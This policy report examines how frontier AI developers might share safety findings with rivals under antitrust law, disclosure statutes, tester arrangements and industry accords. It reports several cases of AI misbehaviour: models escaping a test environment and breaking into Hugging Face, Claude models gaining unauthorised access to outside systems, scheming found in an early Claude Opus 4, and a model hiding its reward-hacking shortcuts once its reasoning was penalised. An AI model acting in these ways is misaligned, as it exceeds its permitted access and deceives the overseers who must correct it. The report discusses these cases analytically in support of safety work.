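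**Injunctions.** The attorney general could still ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defence. A court could also stop companies that acted in good faith if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a joint delay by American developers would let a Chinese competitor take the lead. If the court agreed, the companies would have to end the delay but apparently would not owe damages for it.

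### How did the terms change during drafting?

Representative Bob Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The July bill gives joint delays stronger protection than that version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

| Question | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
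| Who receives the notice? | Justice Department and FTC | Justice Department only |
| Who could seek an injunction under it? | Either agency | The attorney general |
| When would companies lose protection? | When either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition | When they failed to prove their defence, or the attorney general showed a likely increase in risk |

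The June wording left it unclear whether companies could carry out a delay they had lawfully discussed. The July wording removes that doubt. It also removes the agencies' power to end the exemption on their own, because that power would have made lawyers reluctant to rely on the exemption.

The sponsors' public materials give little idea of how far the bill would go. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) focuses on Chinese espionage and refers to "defensive measures", but never mentions delaying a model. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* says that boycotts would stay illegal. But the bill's list of forbidden conduct, which covers boycotts, price fixing and dividing markets, limits only the protection for exchanging information. Price fixing would be very unlikely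 to pass the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but a joint refusal to serve certain customers might pass if the companies said it was for security.

### How would the bill treat three findings?

The bill would treat findings about biological weapons, evasion of oversight and sycophancy quite differently.

| Finding | Does the bill cover it? | Could companies exchange details? | Could they agree to delay? |
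|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives real help with a biological weapon | Yes, if the help is substantial | Yes, without notice | Yes, after notice |
| A model evades oversight | Yes, if it substantially reduces someone's control | Yes, without notice | Yes, after notice |
| A model's sycophancy harms users | No | Only as current law allows | Not under the bill |

In the biological case, the specialists concluded that the model gave real help, which is good evidence that the help is substantial. The developer could send its rival a warning, the score, 20 of the questions and a few transcripts, but should still leave out its launch date.

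Evasion of oversight is harder to classify. The models that escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face clearly reduced their developer's ability to contain them. A model that lies to a fictional supervisor in a simulated job may show only that it could do something similar in real use. The bill's reference to "potential" probably covers a serious case like this, but companies might disagree about when a rare or minor deception counts as substantial.

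Sycophancy fits none of the bill's six categories of protected risks, even if a model encourages the delusions of thousands of vulnerable people. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged sycophancy results in 2025, and would probably be safe doing so under current law. But some lawyers might take the list as a sign that sharing anything else is legally risky. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to the bill stating that the exemption does not make any other exchange unlawful.

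### Which problems would remain?

The bill changes antitrust law but does not settle who owns a finding or what happens if it leaks. A recipient that used a rival's prompts to improve its coding product would lose its antitrust exemption, but the rival would still need a confidentiality agreement to be reasonably sure of protecting its trade secrets. Under the 2015 cyber-sharing law, a company keeps its trade-secret protection when it gives threat information to the federal government. Congress could write a similar rule for exchanges between AI developers.

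Protection from antitrust claims would not remove export controls or ordinary liability for harm. If somebody later used the developer's model in an attack, the victims' lawyers might use the developer's warning as evidence that it had known about the danger. The bill covers state antitrust laws, so far as they are consistent with federal ones, but it would not affect EU or UK competition law.

The bill would also leave sharing voluntary, so companies could still keep quiet to protect their reputations. In the announcement from Sen. Jim Banks's office, Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI argued that companies would at least "lose the excuse for staying silent".

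### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters have also tried to pass the exemption through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the bill as one of the few that Congress must pass each year, which makes it attractive to anyone with an AI proposal. The previous year's version contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI.

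After Latta's House amendment in June, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July. The Congressional Record (*Senate Resolution 801*, 2026) shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means that senators could still take it up later. In September, Gold reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But her headline said they had "sought" it, which suggests that its place in the legislation was no longer certain. By then the argument over a joint slowdown had made any exemption far more controversial.

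It is unclear whether the exemption survived in the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text is dated 8 December. Even if it did, companies could not rely on it until the bill became law.

### Would an exemption invite collusion?

The Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, published its survey of antitrust experts on 17 November. It says they come from across the political spectrum but doesn't say how many replied or name any of them, so readers can't check their affiliations or clients. The Chamber asked them about joint slowdowns, not about exchanging test results.

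Almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption for AI. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation of developers, saying they had shown little incentive to protect the public on their own. These answers deserve some attention even though they are anonymous, particularly because one might expect a business lobby to find more support for relaxing the rules.

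The bill's supporters reply that its safeguards make abuse very unlikely. The safeguards are reasonably strong for an exchange of findings, because the recipient may use what it learns only for security, the company has the burden of proof, and the rivals continue to compete. Gail Slater of the think tank American Compass, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, accepts that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thinks the bill keeps that danger small. Google, the only frontier developer quoted in the sponsors' announcement, also supports the bill, but its support is weaker evidence because it would benefit directly from the exemption.

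The safeguards are much weaker for a joint delay. The companies would write their own description of the risk, and the Justice Department could use their notice only to seek an injunction. The public could not obtain the notice under freedom-of-information law, so four developers could postpone their next models without their customers learning of the agreement. A notice might explain how a model helps with a weapon, which is a good reason to keep some details secret. But the government could safely publish the names of the companies, the general type of risk and the length of the delay.

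Officials would also find it hard to judge whether a delay, such as six more months of testing, was necessary, because most of the evidence would come from the companies that wanted the delay. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that antitrust agencies have the expertise to weigh public safety against competition.

### Is guidance enough?

Several of the Chamber's experts thought that courts could already distinguish real safety work from collusion, and that a standards body could operate under existing law. The most common view was that companies needed no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, and another thought such a letter would suit the issue well but had doubts about the current agencies. Another argument for guidance is that officials can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a statute,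 which matters when the technology changes every few months.

The same flexibility makes guidance less reliable for companies. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them, and a new administration could withdraw a statement on AI too. Guidance also can't stop private lawsuits, and subscribers have already filed one over the public discussion of a slowdown. Still, for low-risk exchanges, such as a warning about a biological hazard, a clear federal statement might persuade most lawyers to approve them.

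The agencies could confirm in a short statement that they do not expect to challenge developers who exchange warnings, test methods and relevant results about serious hazards, provided that the developers leave out prices and launch plans and each decides for itself how to respond. They could also explain how to handle access to a pre-release model, where lawyers have more reason to hesitate. The agencies could publish this without waiting for Congress or for a full replacement of the old guidelines.

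If companies still held back, Congress could pass the bill's protection for exchanging information without its protection for joint delays. Most objections to an exemption would then be much weaker, because current law probably permits most of these exchanges already. That would be too narrow for the proposal in Just Security, which would also let developers agree on longer government testing or limited releases and would therefore require protection for joint restrictions. Congress could deal with those cases separately, for instance by requiring government approval, a public summary and a fixed end date for each delay.

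## Can findings reach competitors without direct exchange?

A developer can let rivals learn of a finding indirectly by publishing it or by showing it to a government tester, an independent evaluator or an industry body that deals with several companies. So far only publication has clearly led a rival to act, as when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records in July 2026. Outside testers see more sensitive material, but they mostly report it back to the company that owns the model.

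| Route | What rivals can learn | How soon | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Conclusions, scores and some methods | Usually when a model comes out | Everything it prints, to customers, attackers and lawyers |
| Government testers | General trends, test software and occasional joint reports | Often months later | Private results, to officials |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the contract allows them to publish | Usually at release or later | Unreleased models and their reasoning, to the evaluator's staff |
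| Planned standards body | Common tests and perhaps incident reports | Not yet operating | Depends on rules that nobody has published |

### Publication

Publishing a finding makes it available to every competitor at once, including companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. Publishing also carries little antitrust risk if the developer makes the decision on its own.

Publication works best when the lesson is general. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that did not mean the model took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

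Any company that trains reasoning models can use this finding. It can check whether penalties in its own training accidentally affect the model's reasoning, and it has good reason to distrust a model that suddenly stops writing about cheating. The finding is almost useless to attackers and reveals little that customers pay for.

The biological finding is much harder to publish. The developer could announce that its model had crossed a danger threshold, but it would have to leave out the prompts, the transcripts and probably the stage of the work at which the model helped. It should also leave out any jailbreak it hasn't yet fixed. Rivals would learn little more than that the model had crossed the threshold, and people who might want to misuse the model would learn this too.

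Disclosure can also bring lawsuits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company violated California's computer-fraud law. A company that finds an incident nobody else has noticed will probably consider that suit before publishing.

Even so, companies have continued to disclose incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, one more than in July, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. Meta's disclosure came in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted Meta's.

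### What do the disclosure laws require?

Companies choose most of what they publish, but California, New York and the EU have begun to set a minimum.

| Rule | What the public sees | What officials receive | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks of using models internally | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
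| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Information about safety protocols | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose whether to sign | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | Full model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An equally capable model trained with less computing power would fall outside the law. Companies may remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

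Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of incidents each year. A rival might therefore read about a serious failure a year after it happened, without learning whose model was involved.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if OpenAI concluded that its models had used deception of that kind.

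A dangerous ability that a developer finds in testing isn't an incident under SB 53. In the biological case, the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model. Before then, the state might learn something from the confidential summaries about internal use, but competitors would not.

As amended, New York's law largely follows California's but has a shorter deadline. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

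The EU code gives officials the most detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the European market. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only that chapter, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on both. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, so it can't simply forward one company's report to another.

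### What can government testers pass on?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models from several companies. They may be the first to notice that two rivals' models share a hazard, but they have limited freedom to tell either company about the other.

The US body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to its announcement, it would get access to major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies, and work with the British institute to give each company feedback. The full terms do not appear to be public, and the announcement did not mention giving one company's results to another. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose a trade secret they learned through their work unless the law authorizes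 it. The British institute has no legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on voluntary cooperation, which it could lose after a leak.

The testers can say much more if the companies agree. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The o1 report compared o1 with Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's earlier ones, so competitors received comparable scores for named models. But the institutes published the reports when the models came out or later, so competitors got the scores no sooner than they would have from a system card.

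Private feedback is faster but reaches only one company. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and described the work publicly that September. A competitor with the same flaws would have had to wait for that public account to learn about them.

Governments can also publish trends. In December 2025 the British institute reported on its tests of more than 30 models. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Developers who read this learn that much stronger safeguards are possible, but not how to build them. The institute's free evaluation software, Inspect, is probably more useful because any company can use it to run the same test in the same way.

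President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary government reviews of new models added another possible route. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the order provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). A clearinghouse could pass on software flaws without naming the company that found them, but a finding about biological weapons would fall outside its cybersecurity scope.

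Officials can still use what they learn from one company's model when they test another's. If CAISI saw one company's model give real help with a biological task, it could write its own test of that ability and run it on the next company's model. The second company would learn about the hazard in its own model, and CAISI wouldn't have to reveal anything about the first company. How often this happens isn't publicly known.

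### How independent are METR and Apollo Research?

METR and Apollo Research are non-governmental evaluators that have tested models from competing developers. They have no general legal right to access a company's systems, so they have to negotiate access, confidentiality duties and freedom to publish.

METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 is unusually clear about the terms of METR's access. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve the report. METR said it had not given any company that power over its other published reports. The approval requirement is a drawback because readers can't know what a draft contained, but METR would have had much weaker evidence without the access.

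Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice in the system card in May 2025. Competitors therefore learned of the finding only when the finished model was ready, although it would have been more useful to them while Anthropic was still fixing the problem.

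In July 2026, OpenAI promised an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research. This is a different kind of job for them because it covers a research model that may never have a system card. Since OpenAI announced the assessment in advance, outsiders would notice if no results appeared. How much rivals learn still depends on what OpenAI and the evaluators agree to publish.

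Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies' safety practices, complained that external reviewers were not truly "independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing". These judgements are compatible because a company can hire many evaluators and still decide what each of them sees.

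Better contracts would help competitors more than additional evaluators would. A developer could keep the right to remove dangerous details and trade secrets but give up the right to block the release of a conclusion. It could also let the evaluator warn other developers about a serious hazard within, say, 14 days, without naming the source. Evaluators could ask for these terms as standard, though each would be reluctant to insist on them if a competing evaluator might accept weaker ones.

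### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

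The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The incident rules matter most for sharing findings. If members had to report near-misses to a central office that circulated the lessons, competitors could learn about a failure much sooner than they do from system cards. If the office didn't pass anything on, competitors would learn nothing from the reports. It is unclear from the published accounts which arrangement the companies intend.

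李 reports that the working group also had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though a model that reached the relevant threshold could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry feared that developers of open models in particular would struggle to help set the standards.

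The group was considering several people for senior posts, including the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had listed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser. It had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Barnes would bring a lot of relevant experience, but if she advised the body while still running METR, she would help set the rules for certifying organisations like her own.

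By early December the companies did not appear to have launched the body or announced its leaders. They have other projects on standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices work across organisations and countries.

### How does the White House accord fit in?

On 29 September, five days after The Information reported the plan, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a two-page voluntary accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined this industry scheme after reportedly helping to stall a government scheme.

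The accord's signatories include SpaceX and Nvidia, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Forum members Amazon and Microsoft. Because SpaceX signed, the accord brings xAI's models into a common safety arrangement with OpenAI's.

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and have an internal team check that these controls work. It should also hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. The committee will "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The findings therefore go to each company's own directors, and none of the four steps sends them to a competitor.

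The pledge to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices is more promising for sharing. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the four steps mostly require each company to police itself, and Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce the commitments.

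The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
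- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

Somewhat oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and probably before the planned Standards Authority can certify any auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her firm sells this kind of assessment.

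The standards due in January are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum. The Standards Authority could eventually supply a common version and a list of approved auditors, but its relation to the accord's regular meetings is unclear. The two could also compete, since Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX had no announced role in the Authority.

The task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports could alert officials early to problems across the industry, but competitors would benefit only if the task force passed the lessons on.

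### Why doesn't an intermediary remove antitrust risk?

Competitors can break antitrust law without speaking to one another. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each company (a spoke) deals with the same intermediary (the hub), which helps them coordinate. A plaintiff has to prove that the competitors also had an understanding with each other, which courts call the rim. Six companies that separately hire the same auditor are not in a conspiracy with each other unless they also have such an understanding.

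Courts can infer an agreement among competitors from circumstantial evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names at the top, asking them to make competing cinemas charge more for tickets. The government had no direct proof that the distributors had discussed it, but the Supreme Court found an agreement. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same request, and each would have risked losing business by going along with it alone.

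Suppose an evaluator writes to six developers that another company's model has given real help with a biological task, and encloses some questions for them to try. Each developer can run the test and make its own decision, so the letter resembles the warnings that carry little risk under the ordinary rules. Now suppose the evaluator asks all six to hold back their next models until March, and says the delay will go ahead only if everyone agrees. This request closely resembles the cinema manager's letter, and both the evaluator and the developers could be liable.

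Shared data can also create antitrust risk without any such request. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage used to train its software would have to be at least 12 months old. An AI standards body that collected launch dates and advised members on when to release would take a similar risk.

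Under EU competition law, a company can be found to have colluded if it learns of a proposal and does not object. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume the agencies that knew of the message had colluded, unless they had, for example, objected to it or reported it. A developer that receives a standards body's proposal for a joint pause should therefore reply in writing that it will make its own decision.

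The government's involvement doesn't make the companies immune either. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who was sceptical of an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. This may reassure lawyers that the FTC won't sue over that meeting. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme, and the Supreme Court held that they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it. Private plaintiffs could use the same reasoning against companies that take part in AI safety talks.

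### Which safeguards help, and what do they cost?

Aggregating results hides each company's position, but an average can also hide the hazard. An intermediary could instead report a count, such as "two of six models crossed the biological threshold". Every member would then know that the danger was real and that its next model might be affected.

Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small group. If six companies take part and one has crossed the threshold, each of the others has only five candidates to consider, and may know that just one of them has a new model in testing. The intermediary can still leave out the company's name, the model's name and the release plans. That removes most of the commercially useful information, even if some members guess which company it is.

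Delaying the release of scores makes them less valuable to a competitor, but delaying a warning defeats its purpose. An intermediary could therefore send an anonymous warning and a test on the day it confirms a hazard, then publish the combined scores six months later, when most of the models are probably on sale. This would keep most of the safety benefit while reducing the antitrust risk.

Independent control matters because a body run by the largest developers could easily favour them. The body's staff shouldn't work for any member, and only they should see the raw reports. Members could commit funding for several years so that none could withdraw its money over an unwelcome finding. An antitrust lawyer should attend the meetings, and the body should leave release decisions to each company. The Standards Authority's founders could write these rules before it opens, when they would be easier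 to agree on.

An evaluator could combine several of these safeguards by running one company's test on another's model. In the biological case, the developer would license its 50 questions to the evaluator, which would run them on a rival's pre-release model. The evaluator would give the score only to the rival, without revealing who wrote the questions. It would need an isolated system in which the rival couldn't record the questions, or they could end up in the rival's training data. It would also need very good security, because after a few years it would hold a detailed record of the most dangerous things that several companies' models could do.
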